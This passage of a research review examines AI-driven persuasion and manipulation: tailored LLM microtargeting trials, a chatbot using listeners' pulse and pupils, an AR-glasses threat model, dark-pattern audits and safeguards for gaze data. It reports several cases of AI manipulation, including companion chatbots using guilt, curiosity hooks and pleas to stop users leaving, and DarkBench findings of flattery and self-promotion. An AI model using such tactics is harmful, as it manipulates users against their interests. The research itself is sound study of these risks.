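Judgements of faces are closer to what an advertiser or a political campaign might want to influence. In *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering Human Perceptual Variability*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a similar method to generate faces with ambiguous expressions, such as a mixture of anger and fear. They collected 22,450 answers from 66 people, who saw each face for 200 milliseconds. Fitting a model to each person added between 1 and 3.5 points over a group model, depending on the network. The researchers did not try to make two people read a face differently.

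Scanning someone's brain may reveal less about how she sees things than asking her. In *Alignment of visual brain encoding models with individual perceptual similarity judgments* (October 2026), Chong, Chen and colleagues studied eight people who had each viewed thousands of pictures in a scanner and spent up to 45 minutes arranging 100 pictures by how similar they seemed. Brain-encoding models fitted to each person's scans did not reproduce the pattern of which people judged similarity alike until the researchers also trained them on each person's judgements. The researchers predicted perception but did not try to change it.

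*NeuroVolve* (2025) describes software that uses a model of one person's brain responses to generate images predicted to produce a strong response in chosen brain regions. The best images for one person resembled each other more than they resembled the best images for other people. But a second set of models scored the images for this comparison, so it concerns predicted rather than measured brain responses.

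Stronger evidence that a model of an individual's brain can be used to control its activity comes from monkeys. In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues, 2025), researchers recorded from about ten sites in a monkey's visual cortex. Overnight, they fitted a model to these sites and used it to alter new pictures. The next day, they recorded the same sites' responses to the original and altered pictures. In one set of tests, changes that were nearly invisible to people pushed a chosen site's activity beyond its usual range while barely affecting the other sites. The method requires electrodes in the brain, and the researchers did not test whether the altered pictures looked different to the monkeys.

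### Looking at an edit without detecting it

People can also look straight at an altered part of a picture without realising it has been altered, as happened in Deng's August 2026 study, which asked people to judge whether AI had edited photographs. Large edits covered 25 to 40% of a picture and received about 60% of viewing time. Small edits covered 5 to 10% and received about 16%, still more than their share of the picture.

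People looked at the edited area in 1,381 of 1,704 viewings of edited pictures, or 81%. The analysis of response times, which covers only correct answers, includes just 841 viewings. Even if people looked at the edit every time they answered correctly, they missed about 540 of the 1,381 edits they looked at, or 39%. The webcams were imprecise, so some of these looks may have fallen beside the edit.

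People can miss an edit in this sense and still see what it shows. Someone who looks at a cat on a bed may see the cat clearly but have no way of knowing that the original photograph showed a dog. A hotel could exploit this by using AI to add a sea view to a bedroom window. The view would be large enough to attract attention but too plausible to raise suspicion, and guests might book the room because they believed the picture. Deng did not measure beliefs or purchases, but this kind of deception would not require an adversarial image or a model of any particular guest.

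## Experiments on persuasion tailored to a person

Political campaigns have long tailored messages to voters' personal details, a practice called microtargeting, but people had to write each version. The language models behind chatbots can write thousands of versions at almost no cost, so each person can get a different argument. Several large trials have tested whether tailoring makes messages more persuasive. A much smaller trial tested a chatbot that received readings from the listener's body.

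### Trials that found gains

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people debate questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each person argued an assigned side for about ten minutes against either another person or OpenAI's GPT-4. The researchers told some opponents the person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. They instructed GPT-4 to use these facts to choose arguments that would convince that person.

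When GPT-4 had the personal facts, the odds that people would agree more with their opponent were 81.2% higher than when they debated a human without those facts. (The odds are the number of people who agree more divided by the number who don't.) GPT-4 without the facts raised the odds by 21.9% compared with the human, though this could be due to chance. The facts therefore made GPT-4's own odds about 49% higher (1.812 / 1.219 = 1.49). If 30 of 100 people would agree more after debating a human, about 34 would after debating GPT-4 without the facts and about 44 after debating it with them.

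The comparison between the two versions of GPT-4 included about 150 people per version and was barely statistically significant (*P* = 0.04). The true gain could be anywhere from almost nothing to more than a doubling of the odds. Later work has sometimes confused the two comparisons. For example, *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) cites 81.2% as the gain over a persuader without personal data. Its own experiment tailored every persuasive AI message, so it had no untailored messages for comparison.

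Advertising trials have a similar problem with baselines. Most of the experiments in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people preferred messages that suited their personality or values. For instance, extraverts compared an iPhone ad written for extraverts with one written for introverts. Of the 33 effects the researchers tested, 20 were significant. But a seller who knew nothing about a customer would show her an ordinary ad, so that would be a better baseline than an ad written for the opposite personality.

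The last experiment did include ordinary ads. The researchers had personality scores for 297 people from several months earlier. ChatGPT used each person's most pronounced trait to write ads for a weekend in Rome and a pair of sneakers. People rated the personalised Rome ad 0.24 points higher than the ordinary one on a seven-point scale, and said they would pay $58 more for the trip. If the differences in ratings followed a bell curve, about 56% of people would have preferred the personalised ad. The differences for the sneakers were not significant, and nobody had to pay for either product.

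### Trials that found little or no gain

Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, used GPT-4 to write messages of about 200 words on four political issues for an experiment with 8,587 Americans. Some people read a message based on up to nine facts about them, some read one based on false facts, and some read one written for nobody in particular. Compared with reading nothing, the untargeted message raised support by 6.20 percentage points, the accurately targeted one by 4.83 and the falsely targeted one by 3.12. The difference between the untargeted and accurately targeted messages was not significant. Using more facts about a person didn't reliably make the messages more persuasive.

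The untargeted message raised support for NATO by 8.37 points, compared with 5.62 for accurate targeting and 0.96 for false targeting. Comparing only accurate and false targeting would therefore make targeting look very effective, even though the untargeted message worked better. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that the most persuasive arguments may appeal to nearly everyone, or that GPT-4 may have relied on stereotypes about people's political views.

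Two researchers from the advertising trials, Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz, objected that the messages were barely tailored and used demographic facts instead of richer psychological ones. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, accept the first point but answer the second by noting that demographic facts strongly shape political attitudes and are the data campaigns actually have.

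*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest trial, in which nearly 77,000 British adults talked with one of 19 language models about political issues. The researchers personalised the conversations by giving the model the person's starting opinion and reasons for it, training models on conversations labelled with personal data, or using a second model to pick replies likely to persuade that person. On average, personalisation moved opinions by an extra 0.43 points on a 100-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), about 5% of the 9.4 points by which the average conversation moved them. Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence added 2.29 points over a basic instruction to be persuasive.

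Smaller trials could easily miss a gain of 0.43 points. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) designed two experiments, each with more than 1,800 people, to detect differences of at least 2 points. They found no clear advantage for messages tailored to the reader. The *P* value Hackenburg and Margetts report for their comparison implies that the effect of accurate targeting could be from about −3.6 to +0.8 points, so their result is also compatible with a small gain.

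### Why the results differ

Two trials from 2026 help explain the disagreement. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) asked 407 people whether a fictional city should approve a budget that experts recommended for a flood barrier. An AI assistant then argued against the experts. It used the same prewritten arguments with everybody, but for some people it explained them with analogies from their work or hobbies. Its tone was warm for some people, with praise and emojis, and neutral for others. The assistant was most persuasive when it was neutral and used no personal analogies. Adding either personal analogies or warmth made it less persuasive, but adding both made it about as persuasive as the neutral version without analogies.

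The assistant introduced its analogies by mentioning the person's background, which may have put some people off. Still, the result suggests that adding personal details to the same argument does little to make it more persuasive. This fits with Argyle and colleagues' one-sentence summaries of their messages, which showed that tailored and generic messages made largely the same arguments. Tailoring may help mainly when it changes which reasons a person hears. An ad for Rome can describe nightlife to one person and museums to another, but an ad for sneakers has fewer selling points to choose from. Salvi and colleagues found no difference in style between GPT-4's tailored and untailored arguments, and suspect that GPT-4 raised different issues when tailoring. No one has tested this explanation directly.

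In two experiments, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, 2026) had people read short charity appeals and choose how much of a real ten-cent bonus to donate. Personalised appeals did better than generic ones in the second experiment but not in the first, where appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person did worse. This resembles the pattern in the political messages, where getting someone's details wrong seemed to reduce persuasion more than getting them right increased it.

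| Trial | People | Tailored message compared with | Outcome | Effect of tailoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matz and colleagues, last experiment | 297 | Ordinary ad | Rating out of 7 | +0.24 for Rome; not significant for sneakers |
| Salvi and colleagues | About 300 in the two GPT-4 groups | GPT-4 without personal facts | Odds of greater agreement | About +49% |
| Hackenburg and Margetts | 8,587 | Untargeted message | Support for a policy | −1.37 points, not significant |
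| Argyle and colleagues | 1,862 and 1,819 | Generic message | Opinion on a policy | No clear difference |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | 76,977 | Conversation without personal data | Agreement with a statement | +0.43 points |
| Yazan and colleagues | 407 | Same arguments without personal analogies | Confidence in the experts | Less persuasive in a neutral tone |
| Caffier and colleagues | 658 and 642 | Generic appeal | Donations and ratings | Gain in the second experiment only |

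*The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* reports that people rated political ads as more persuasive when the ads suited their openness to experience, a personality trait, but these ratings do not show that anyone's opinion changed. Yazan and colleagues also describe political experiments by Lin and colleagues in which an analysis after the fact suggested that personalisation was the most effective strategy. When the researchers added a control group that received no personalised answers, they found no significant difference.

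The best estimate for political opinions is therefore a small gain from tailoring. Newer models may do better. When Matz and colleagues gave ChatGPT several personality traits at once, it wrote a separate sentence for each trait instead of one coherent appeal, which current models could probably avoid. Yazan and colleagues used a much newer model, GPT-5.4, but they fixed its arguments in advance, so their experiment barely tested whether it could choose better arguments for each person.

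### Better arguments or a better moment

A shopping app could persuade someone to buy a warranty by giving her a better reason, or by giving her the same reason when she is tired. The second method comes closer to bypassing her reasoning, but the microtargeting trials mostly tested the first. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the number of factual claims a chatbot made explained 44% of the variation in persuasion between their experimental conditions, so people seemed to respond to evidence, or to what looked like evidence.

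Telling one version of GPT-4o to concentrate on facts reduced the share of its claims that were accurate from 78% to 62%. But lying did not explain why the chatbots were persuasive, since telling another model to invent information did not significantly change how persuasive it was.

To isolate the effect of timing, researchers would have to give everyone the same argument, some at a random moment and others at a moment chosen from their gaze or pulse. None of the trials in the table did this. The gaze experiments with gambles changed when people had to choose, but didn't present them with arguments. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found that studies almost never measure the psychological processes behind persuasion, so they provide little evidence about whether a tailored message gave people better reasons or reached them when they were in a receptive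 mood.

### A chatbot with access to pulse and pupils

The chatbot experiment by Wei and colleagues is the closest test so far of whether software can use a person's bodily state to persuade them. Each of the 24 participants had four conversations with GPT-4 Turbo. During the first two, they did not know that the chatbot could receive their heart rate and pupil size from the headset. It received these readings in only one of those conversations. The researchers then told participants about the sensing and repeated both conditions in the last two conversations.

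Before the announcement, people rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 when it had the readings and 2.33 when it did not, a difference of 1.42 points (95% confidence interval 0.66 to 2.17). After the announcement, the difference was 0.33 points and could have been due to chance.

Opinions moved towards the chatbot's position in 53% of conversations with the readings and 26% of those without them. These figures combine conversations from before and after the announcement, so they don't measure the effect of hidden sensing alone. With the readings, opinions moved an average of 0.57 points further on a seven-point scale, though the confidence interval extended down to 0.06. One participant thought the chatbot's points were valid but held too strong an opinion to change it.

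The researchers added the readings together with instructions to adapt to the person's state, so it is unclear which of the two caused the difference. In the pilot study, judges seldom saw emotional adaptation unless the chatbot had both. This may not mean the readings were essential, because a language model told to infer a state from some numbers will probably infer one even if the numbers are meaningless.

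The measurements were also crude. For each turn of the conversation, the chatbot received a measure of how much the person's heart rate and pupil size had varied, along with the person's resting averages. Each turn included the time the person spent speaking, which can itself change heart rate. Wei and colleagues treat the readings as ambiguous clues and did not validate the chatbot's inferences. The chatbot's more assertive manner may also have swayed people.

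The effect of the announcement is just as hard to interpret. Participants could not forget that a device was sensing them once they had been told, so the researchers always made the announcement halfway through. Persuasiveness ratings then fell abruptly by an estimated 1.57 points, which makes gradual boredom an unlikely explanation. But the second half of the session began at the same time, and no comparison group began that half without hearing the announcement. Opinion change showed no similar fall, so participants may have become more critical of the chatbot without becoming harder to persuade.

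A larger experiment could separate these causes by randomly assigning people to four chatbots that argue about the same topics:

- one with neither instructions nor readings;
- one with the instructions alone;
- one with the instructions and another person's readings;
- one with the instructions and the listener's own readings.

The last two would both receive realistic readings, so a difference in how persuasive they were would show how much accurate information about the listener helps. If they were equally persuasive, the readings would probably only be prompting the chatbot to adopt a certain style. The researchers could tell a random half of each group about the sensing beforehand. In separate sessions, they could pause the conversation to ask people how they felt and compare the answers with the chatbot's inferences.

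Such an experiment would need far more than 24 people. Suppose using the listener's own readings changed opinions in 53% of conversations and using another person's readings changed them in 40%. If each participant had one conversation, the researchers would need about 230 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

### The closed-loop argument about AI glasses

Rosenberg (2026) argues in *AI-powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation* that augmented reality glasses, which add computer-generated objects to the wearer's view, could sense the wearer's reactions all day. Rosenberg compares their possible effect on a wearer to a thermostat's effect on a house. A thermostat repeatedly measures the temperature and turns the heating on or off until the house reaches the temperature its owner wants. With the glasses, a sponsor would set the goal,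 such as selling a car. In a closed loop, sensors would detect the wearer's reactions and a generative AI system would adjust what the wearer saw and heard until the wearer did what the sponsor wanted.

In Rosenberg's main example, a man who wants a new car sits in a coffeehouse. While he looks away, his glasses add a realistic couple at the next table. Once his gaze or pupils suggest that he is listening, the couple start praising a particular car. If he pays more attention when they mention the engine, they talk about performance. If his attention fades when they mention the sound system, they change the subject.

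The example is hypothetical, and Rosenberg reports no experiment on it. The loop would need a sensor that measures what it is meant to control. A thermometer does this for a house's heating, but gaze does not reveal whether the man is interested in the engine or annoyed by the noise. The experiment by Wei and colleagues does not show that pulse and pupil size could distinguish the two. Still, a car seller might benefit from learning which subjects hold the man's attention, even without knowing how he feels.

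Rosenberg also assumes that adjusting to someone's reactions increases influence. Studies of ordinary conversation, in which a chatbot can respond to what a person says, provide some evidence for this. Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversations were 41 to 52% more persuasive than a single 200-word message, though Argyle and colleagues found no clear advantage for conversation. Conversations can also contain more information than one message, so adjustment may not explain the whole difference.

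Another experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues resembles the loop more closely. They trained a model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion, given the conversation so far. At each turn, a chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to change the person's opinion most. This added 2.32 points to the persuasive effect of open-source models, but only about 0.6 points for leading commercial ones. Software can therefore become more persuasive by predicting reactions from words alone. Adding each person's profile to the predictions made less than a point of difference.

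Rosenberg expects AI systems to have several advantages over the people they talk to. The evidence best supports their ability to produce more information than a person can check, and this ability does not depend on glasses. Another expected advantage, knowing the person's background, helped only a little in the largest trial.

Rosenberg also expects such systems to learn over time which tactics work on each individual. None of these trials followed a chatbot as it learned about one person over weeks or months, so they cannot rule this out. How fast a system could learn would depend on how often it got feedback. A system selling cars would find out whether a particular person buys one perhaps once in several years. It would have to learn from that person's attention instead, and might become very good at holding it without selling anything. It could learn much faster from things the person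 buys every day, such as coffee.

The coffeehouse couple also differ from the chatbots in these trials in that the man does not know they are artificial. Hackenburg and colleagues paid people to take part and doubt that many would choose to have long political conversations with a chatbot. The couple could start talking within the man's hearing without his agreement, although he could ignore them. If he believed they were real customers, the glasses would have deceived him even with a fixed script and no sensor running. To measure what the loop adds, researchers would have to compare that fixed script with one that responds to the wearer's reactions and one that responds to a recording of someone else's.

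## Audits of dark patterns and attention tracking in deployed products

Ordinary websites and apps already steer people with dark patterns. These are buttons, menus, messages and other interface designs that lead users to make choices they would not otherwise make, often against their interests. Harry Brignull coined the term in 2010 and collected examples from shopping and travel websites. Researchers and regulators have since audited thousands of products to count dark patterns, and experimenters have measured how much these designs change people's choices.

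### How auditors find dark patterns

*Dark Patterns at Scale* (Mathur, Acar and colleagues, 2019) examined about 11,000 shopping sites using a crawler, a program that visits web pages automatically. The crawler simulated a shopper by finding products, adding them to the cart and going to the checkout. Software grouped similar pieces of text from about 53,000 product pages, and the researchers searched the groups for dark patterns. They found 1,818 instances on 1,254 sites, or 11.1% of those crawled. The true share was probably higher, because they analysed only text and would have missed, for example, a refusal button that was hard to see because of its colour.

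Mathur and colleagues describe dark patterns by five traits. An asymmetric design makes one choice harder than another, such as by moving the option to refuse cookies to a separate page. A covert design hides its effect, as when a shop lists an unappealing product only to make another look like good value. A deceptive design creates a false belief, such as a "limited-time" discount that restarts whenever the shopper reloads the page. The other two traits are hiding or delaying information and restricting the available choices. The covert trait resembles Susser and colleagues' hidden influence, and the deceptive trait fits Noggle's account of manipulation as inducing mistakes.

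The researchers do not count everything that helps a shop sell as a dark pattern. A returns policy, for example, may encourage people to buy, but it does not undermine their decision. They also found 22 companies that supplied shops with ready-made dark patterns, so a shop could display a misleading message without having designed it.

Regulators usually have people check products by hand instead of using crawlers. For the Global Privacy Enforcement Network's *GPEN Sweep 2024* (2024), staff from 26 privacy authorities spent a week trying to adjust privacy settings, find privacy information and delete accounts on 1,010 websites and apps. They encountered at least one dark pattern on 97% of the websites and apps. The European Commission's *Behavioural study on unfair commercial practices in the digital environment* (2023) gives the same figure for the most popular websites and apps in the EU.

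The privacy authorities used a much broader definition of dark patterns, so the difference between 11% and 97% does not show that dark patterns became nine times as common. Their definition included privacy policies that were longer than 3,000 words or hard to understand, which applied to 89% of the policies they read. They also chose which industries to examine, so their sample does not represent the whole internet. Their narrower findings are better evidence of how products steer users. When sites and apps offered a privacy choice, 57% made the less private option more prominent, and 55% of the people who tried to delete an account could not find out how.

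AI agents can now do some of this auditing. Sun, Vekaria and Nithyanand (2026), in *On the Suitability of LLM-Driven Agents for Dark Pattern Audits*, tested a GPT-5 agent on the websites of data brokers, companies that trade in personal information. California law entitles people to request the information a broker holds about them. The agent had to find out how to make a request and label any dark patterns it encountered along the way.

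The researchers compared its labels with human labels for 100 sites. The two human annotators did not always agree about what counts as a dark pattern either. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.52 on the first 20 sites and, after discussing their differences, 0.74 on the next 20.

With only definitions, the agent gave the right label 70.8% of the time. Telling it to act as an auditor reduced this to 63.6%, because it raised more false alarms. With worked examples and step-by-step reasoning, it reached 86.7% and found 74.4% of the dark patterns that people had labelled. These figures exclude sites where the agent could not finish the task, for example because a security check blocked it.

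### How much dark patterns change choices

University of Chicago Law School's *Dark Patterns* describes an experiment in which Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz offered people a fictitious identity-theft protection service that participants believed they would have to pay for. In the version published in 2021, 11.3% of people shown a neutral offer accepted it, compared with 25.8% of those who saw mild dark patterns and 41.9% of those who saw aggressive ones.

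For a later experiment, Strahilevitz and three other researchers built a realistic video-streaming website and asked more than 1,700 people to sign up. Half were told to choose the most private settings, while the others chose as they normally would. Some versions of the site made important information less prominent, required extra clicks for privacy or repeatedly asked people to reconsider. These dark patterns led people to give up more privacy, including many who were trying to protect it. This suggests that dark patterns can work even on people who know what they want and are on their guard.

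Dark patterns and clearer pages can both change what people choose, so a change in behaviour alone does not show that a design harmed anyone. In *The transaction test* (2026), Bogliacino, Pejsachowicz and colleagues therefore measured whether dark patterns made people choose against their own preferences. They asked 7,430 people in six European countries how much they would pay to keep a company from selling their data. They then offered each person two entertainment packages, one of which was cheaper but allowed the customer's data to be sold. The discount was always €2.50 less than the value the person had put on data protection, so choosing the cheaper package contradicted their earlier answer. People earned more if their choice matched that answer.

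When people had time to think, 37.8% made inconsistent choices on a plain page, compared with 47.3% on pages with dark patterns. Hiding the information about data behind three dots raised this share the most, by about 12 percentage points. An emotional message promising personalised suggestions raised it by 6 points.

The researchers also tested a simple kind of personalisation. Some people saw the emotional message beside a picture that matched their personality and gender. Extraverts, for instance, saw friends watching television together, and introverts saw one person relaxing alone. The picture increased inconsistent choices by a further 3.8 points, but this could have been chance. Nobody saw the message with a generic or mismatched picture, so even a real increase might have come from any attractive picture. The experiment gives little evidence that personalising a dark pattern makes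 it much stronger, though a single personality trait is a crude basis for personalisation.

Time pressure had almost as much effect as the dark patterns. When people lost money for every second they took, 45.5% chose inconsistently on the page without dark patterns, nearly 8 percentage points more than without time pressure. Dark patterns then raised the figure to 50.9%, a smaller increase than they caused when people weren't rushed. Bogliacino and colleagues suggest that some of the people a dark pattern would have misled were already making mistakes because of the hurry. A seller who could detect that a customer was in a hurry might therefore profit from it, with less need for a deceptive page.

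In a second experiment, the researchers assigned people a value for data protection and paid them according to their choices. One interface used coloured buttons and emotional wording to promote the package that sold data, and increased inconsistent choices by 18 points. Another used the same techniques to promote the package that protected data, and reduced inconsistent choices by 15 points. Under the test, the second design counts as an improvement because it led to better choices. Susser and colleagues might still call it manipulation if people did not realise how it influenced them.

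### Hiding, highlighting and interrupting

Many dark patterns seem to work through attention. A bright "accept" button draws the eye away from a dull "refuse" button, a hidden option goes unseen, and a repeated prompt interrupts what the person was doing. Some of these methods are more effective than others.

*Designing Consent* (Farronato, Fradkin and Lin, 2025) compared hiding and highlighting options on real websites. Volunteers installed a browser extension that showed them one of six cookie banners, chosen at random, when they visited a new site. The extension then carried out their choice wherever it could. In the first phase the researchers told volunteers which sites to visit, and in the second they observed a week of ordinary browsing.

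Moving the option to reject all cookies behind an extra click reduced rejections by 17.8% in the first phase and 9.4% in the second. Putting "accept all" at the top of the list increased acceptance by at most 3.8%, and greying out the other options increased it by less than 2%. The small effect of greying out is consistent with the laboratory experiments on gaze, in which steering attention changed only a few choices per hundred. A design can be very common and have little effect, so the privacy authorities' count of prominent buttons is a poor measure of harm.

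People who want to reject cookies can find a grey button by looking for it, but not one that is hidden behind an extra click. Farronato and colleagues did not record where people looked, so the extra click may have worked either because people did not notice the option or because reaching it was too much trouble. If people notice that they can reject cookies elsewhere but do not bother, predicting their gaze would do little to strengthen the effect. Gaze prediction might matter more for a cancel button on a crowded account page, because customers do not know where to look for it, whereas most people have seen hundreds of cookie banners.

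Closing the cookie banner without choosing was the second most common response during ordinary browsing. On most American websites this accepts cookies, but 52.2% of participants thought it rejected them. Paying more attention to the close button would not correct this mistake unless the banner also explained what the button does.

Interruptions are harder to audit because they may be spread over weeks. The privacy authorities found that 35% of sites and apps with accounts asked people more than once to reconsider deleting their account, but the authorities' visits were too brief to detect a prompt that returned every few days. Interruptions can also protect people. Zac, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Dark patterns and consumer vulnerability*, conclude that dark patterns work best when a purchase requires no further action, such as when a shop has stored the customer's payment details.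 Entering a card number gives the customer another chance to notice what she is buying.

### Chatbots that keep people talking

A chatbot can steer people without buttons or banners, so auditors have to examine what it writes. DarkBench, a benchmark that Esben Kran and colleagues published in 2025, contains 660 prompts designed to elicit six kinds of behaviour, such as flattery, favouring the developer's own products and encouraging the user to see the chatbot as a friend. Other AI models judged replies from 14 chatbot models and found such behaviour in 48% of cases on average. Ordinary users would probably encounter it less often, because the researchers wrote the prompts to bring it out. Newer models have also replaced the ones in the study.

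De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, audited how six popular AI companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. These apps offer chatbots for friendship, romance or emotional support, and their makers often earn more when people use them for longer. In each of 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges, and then the researchers sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". Two people classified the replies.

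Five of the apps tried to keep the user from leaving in 374 of 1,000 replies to farewells, or 37.4%. The rate ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies made the chatbot sound hurt, hinted at something the user would miss, or described the chatbot holding the user back. The sixth app, a mental health app called Flourish, never used these tactics, and including it lowers the overall rate to 31%. The researchers generated or scripted the user's side of every conversation, although the paper's abstract describes the 1,200 farewells as real.

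The audit shows what the apps do, but not whether their makers intended it. On three of the apps, the researchers talked to randomly chosen popular characters, and a dramatic character may refuse to let someone leave because that suits the role. A language model might also have learned the behaviour from human conversations. The makers' business models give them a reason to encourage the behaviour, or at least not to remove it, but establishing intent would require seeing their instructions to the models and their training records.

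To test whether the tactics work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 people talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot gave one of six replies, five of them modelled on tactics from the audit. People could then leave at once or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

| Chatbot's reply to the farewell | Average time spent afterwards | Average messages sent afterwards |
|---|---|---|
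| Neutral goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| Hint that it had one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
| Pretending to grab the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Complaint that the user had not answered | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Complaint that the user was leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Plea not to leave it | 42 seconds | 0.9 |

The tactics reportedly increased the number of messages people sent by up to 14 times. The time people spent increased about sixfold at most, by less than a minute and a half. The neutral goodbye used for comparison also gave people nothing to answer. The experiment did not test a harmless question, such as whether the user wanted a reminder for tomorrow, which might have kept some of them talking too.

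There is better evidence that enjoyment was not why people stayed. The hint worked by making them curious, and it did not increase how much they expected to enjoy continuing. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people had replied to one of the five tactics. In about three quarters of them, the person repeated that they wanted to leave. Many did so politely, and one offered to come back after eight o'clock.

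The hint did not depend on a long relationship or knowledge of the individual. In another experiment with 1,160 people, it worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after fifteen, and every participant who received it saw the same sentence. The chatbot only had to recognise a goodbye, much as the software in the gaze-timing experiments only had to detect where someone was looking. The hint may not reach many users, though, because many leave without saying goodbye. Between 11.5% and 23.2% of real conversations from three chatbots contained a farewell.

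The most effective tactic, the hint, carried little risk of driving customers away. In the last experiment, 1,137 people each read one of the replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The average rating was 46 out of 100 for the neutral reply, 74 for the reply that pretended to grab the user, and about 43 for the hint, even though people rated the hint as more manipulative than the neutral reply. A company that kept whichever message held users longest and drove the fewest away would therefore probably keep the hint.

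### What products record about attention

Most products that adapt to a person's attention rely on records of behaviour, which only suggest where that attention went. TikTok said in a 2020 explanation of its video feed that finishing a long video counts as a strong sign of interest. YouTube's graph of the most replayed moments, which Sahu and Pandey used to test TRIBE v2, comes from similar records.

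Advertisers also measure attention indirectly. Under a widely used industry standard, an ordinary display ad counts as viewable if at least half of it is on the screen for one continuous second. Meeting this standard shows only that a person could have seen the ad. Companies that sell attention scores combine viewability records with other information, including eye-tracking data from paid panels, to estimate how much attention an ad received. Like AdGazer's predictions, these estimates do not require recording the customer's own eyes.

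Headsets can record gaze directly, but companies differ in how much of that data they share with apps. Apple says that its Vision Pro does not share where a wearer is looking, and sends apps only the final selection when the wearer taps two fingers together. Meta said that the Quest Pro processes images of the eyes and then deletes them, but that apps can receive the resulting gaze data if the wearer gives permission. A shopping app on the Quest Pro could therefore detect that a wearer kept looking at a coat she never selected, which Apple's design should prevent. These are the companies' own descriptions, and an auditor would have to examine what data leaves the headsets to confirm them.

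### Feeds that rank by engagement

Social media feeds are probably the most familiar products that adapt to each person's past behaviour. Many rank posts by predicted engagement, meaning how likely the user is to click, share, like or keep watching. But people may engage with posts they would rather not see, just as drivers slow down to look at an accident.

Smitha Milli and colleagues audited the engagement-based algorithm on Twitter, now called X. They asked users about posts the algorithm had selected for them and posts they would have seen in a chronological feed. The algorithm showed more emotionally charged posts and more hostility towards political opponents. Users said the political posts it selected made them feel worse about the other side, and they did not prefer those posts, so in this case predicting what people would respond to was a poor way to find out what they wanted.

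Ranking posts by what users said they wanted reduced the anger and hostility in the feed. But it might also show people more posts from their own political side, so stated preferences aren't a perfect guide to what a feed should contain either.

The audit did not include a feed ranked by what a typical user engages with, so it does not show how much individual modelling contributed.

### Why audits can miss personalised designs

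None of these audits tested whether a product had adapted its buttons, layout or timing to one person's attention, so they cannot show whether companies do this. Staff in the Global Privacy Enforcement Network's sweep could judge only the pages they saw, and the network states that the sweep did not cover algorithms that steer users, sometimes without their awareness.

Ordinary auditing methods also remove the information that a personalised design would use, because crawlers have no viewing habits and new accounts have no history. De Freitas and colleagues started every conversation afresh so that earlier ones would not affect the results. This made sense for measuring an app's default behaviour, but it would hide anything the app does only after learning about someone. Crawlers may also stop too early. The detection tool in *Emergent Dark Patterns in AI-Generated User Interfaces* (2026)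 missed dark patterns that appeared several clicks into a site.

Sun and colleagues report that their AI agent had limited information about which parts of a page stood out visually. A person would notice a flashing offer drawing attention away from the cancel button, but an agent that mostly reads the page's code might record only that both were present.

An auditor who saw a personalised page might not recognise that it was personalised. Suppose a subscription service puts the cancel button where each customer seldom looks. An auditor creates 200 test accounts, 100 with a history of ignoring the bottom of the page and 100 with a history of ignoring the top. The button appears at the bottom for 80 accounts in the first group and 20 in the second, and at the top for the rest. Across all 200 accounts, it appears in each position half the time, which would look like a routine comparison of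 two layouts to an auditor who didn't know the histories. The auditor would have to group the accounts by viewing history to discover that the service was hiding the button.

Test accounts of this kind are easy to make if the service relies on scrolling and pausing, because a program can imitate both. A headset is much harder to test this way because the auditor would have to supply realistic eye movements. Real users could donate recordings of what they saw. Farronato and colleagues have shown that volunteers will install an extension that monitors and alters parts of their browsing, and a similar tool could record where each site places its buttons.

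An auditor with access to the company's systems could get a clearer answer. The auditor would need to know which attention data the software receives, which layouts it can choose from and what outcome it is optimized to increase. The auditor could then rerun the same decision with another customer's attention data and see whether the cancel button moved.

Companies may already have evidence of how their layouts affect users. Bogliacino and colleagues note that companies test most website changes by showing different versions to different users and comparing the results. Records of these tests could show whether a layout reduced cancellations. If the company had also tested a layout chosen for a typical customer, the records could show how much individual modelling added to the effect.

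## Tests of technical and design safeguards

A safeguard can stop an app from sensing a shopper's gaze, predicting her response, adapting the page or affecting her choice. Engineers have tested many ways of hiding or blurring gaze data, but usually to stop apps from identifying people rather than influencing them. Experiments with warnings do measure influence, but mostly the influence of words.

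### Keeping gaze data away from apps

One way to protect gaze data is to process it on the glasses or headset instead of sending it to a company's servers. *OpenGlass* (2026), which describes prototype smart glasses, notes that on-device processing requires a lot of computing power and memory for such a small device. It adds that the large companies developing smart glasses often depend on collecting data and selling targeted advertising.

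Local processing makes leaks less likely, but software on the device can still draw conclusions from the data. The system in *GazeMind*, for example, can estimate mental load without a remote server. A shopping app with access to the estimates could use them to time its offers without any recording leaving the glasses. *GazeMind* recommends giving only the user access to the estimates.

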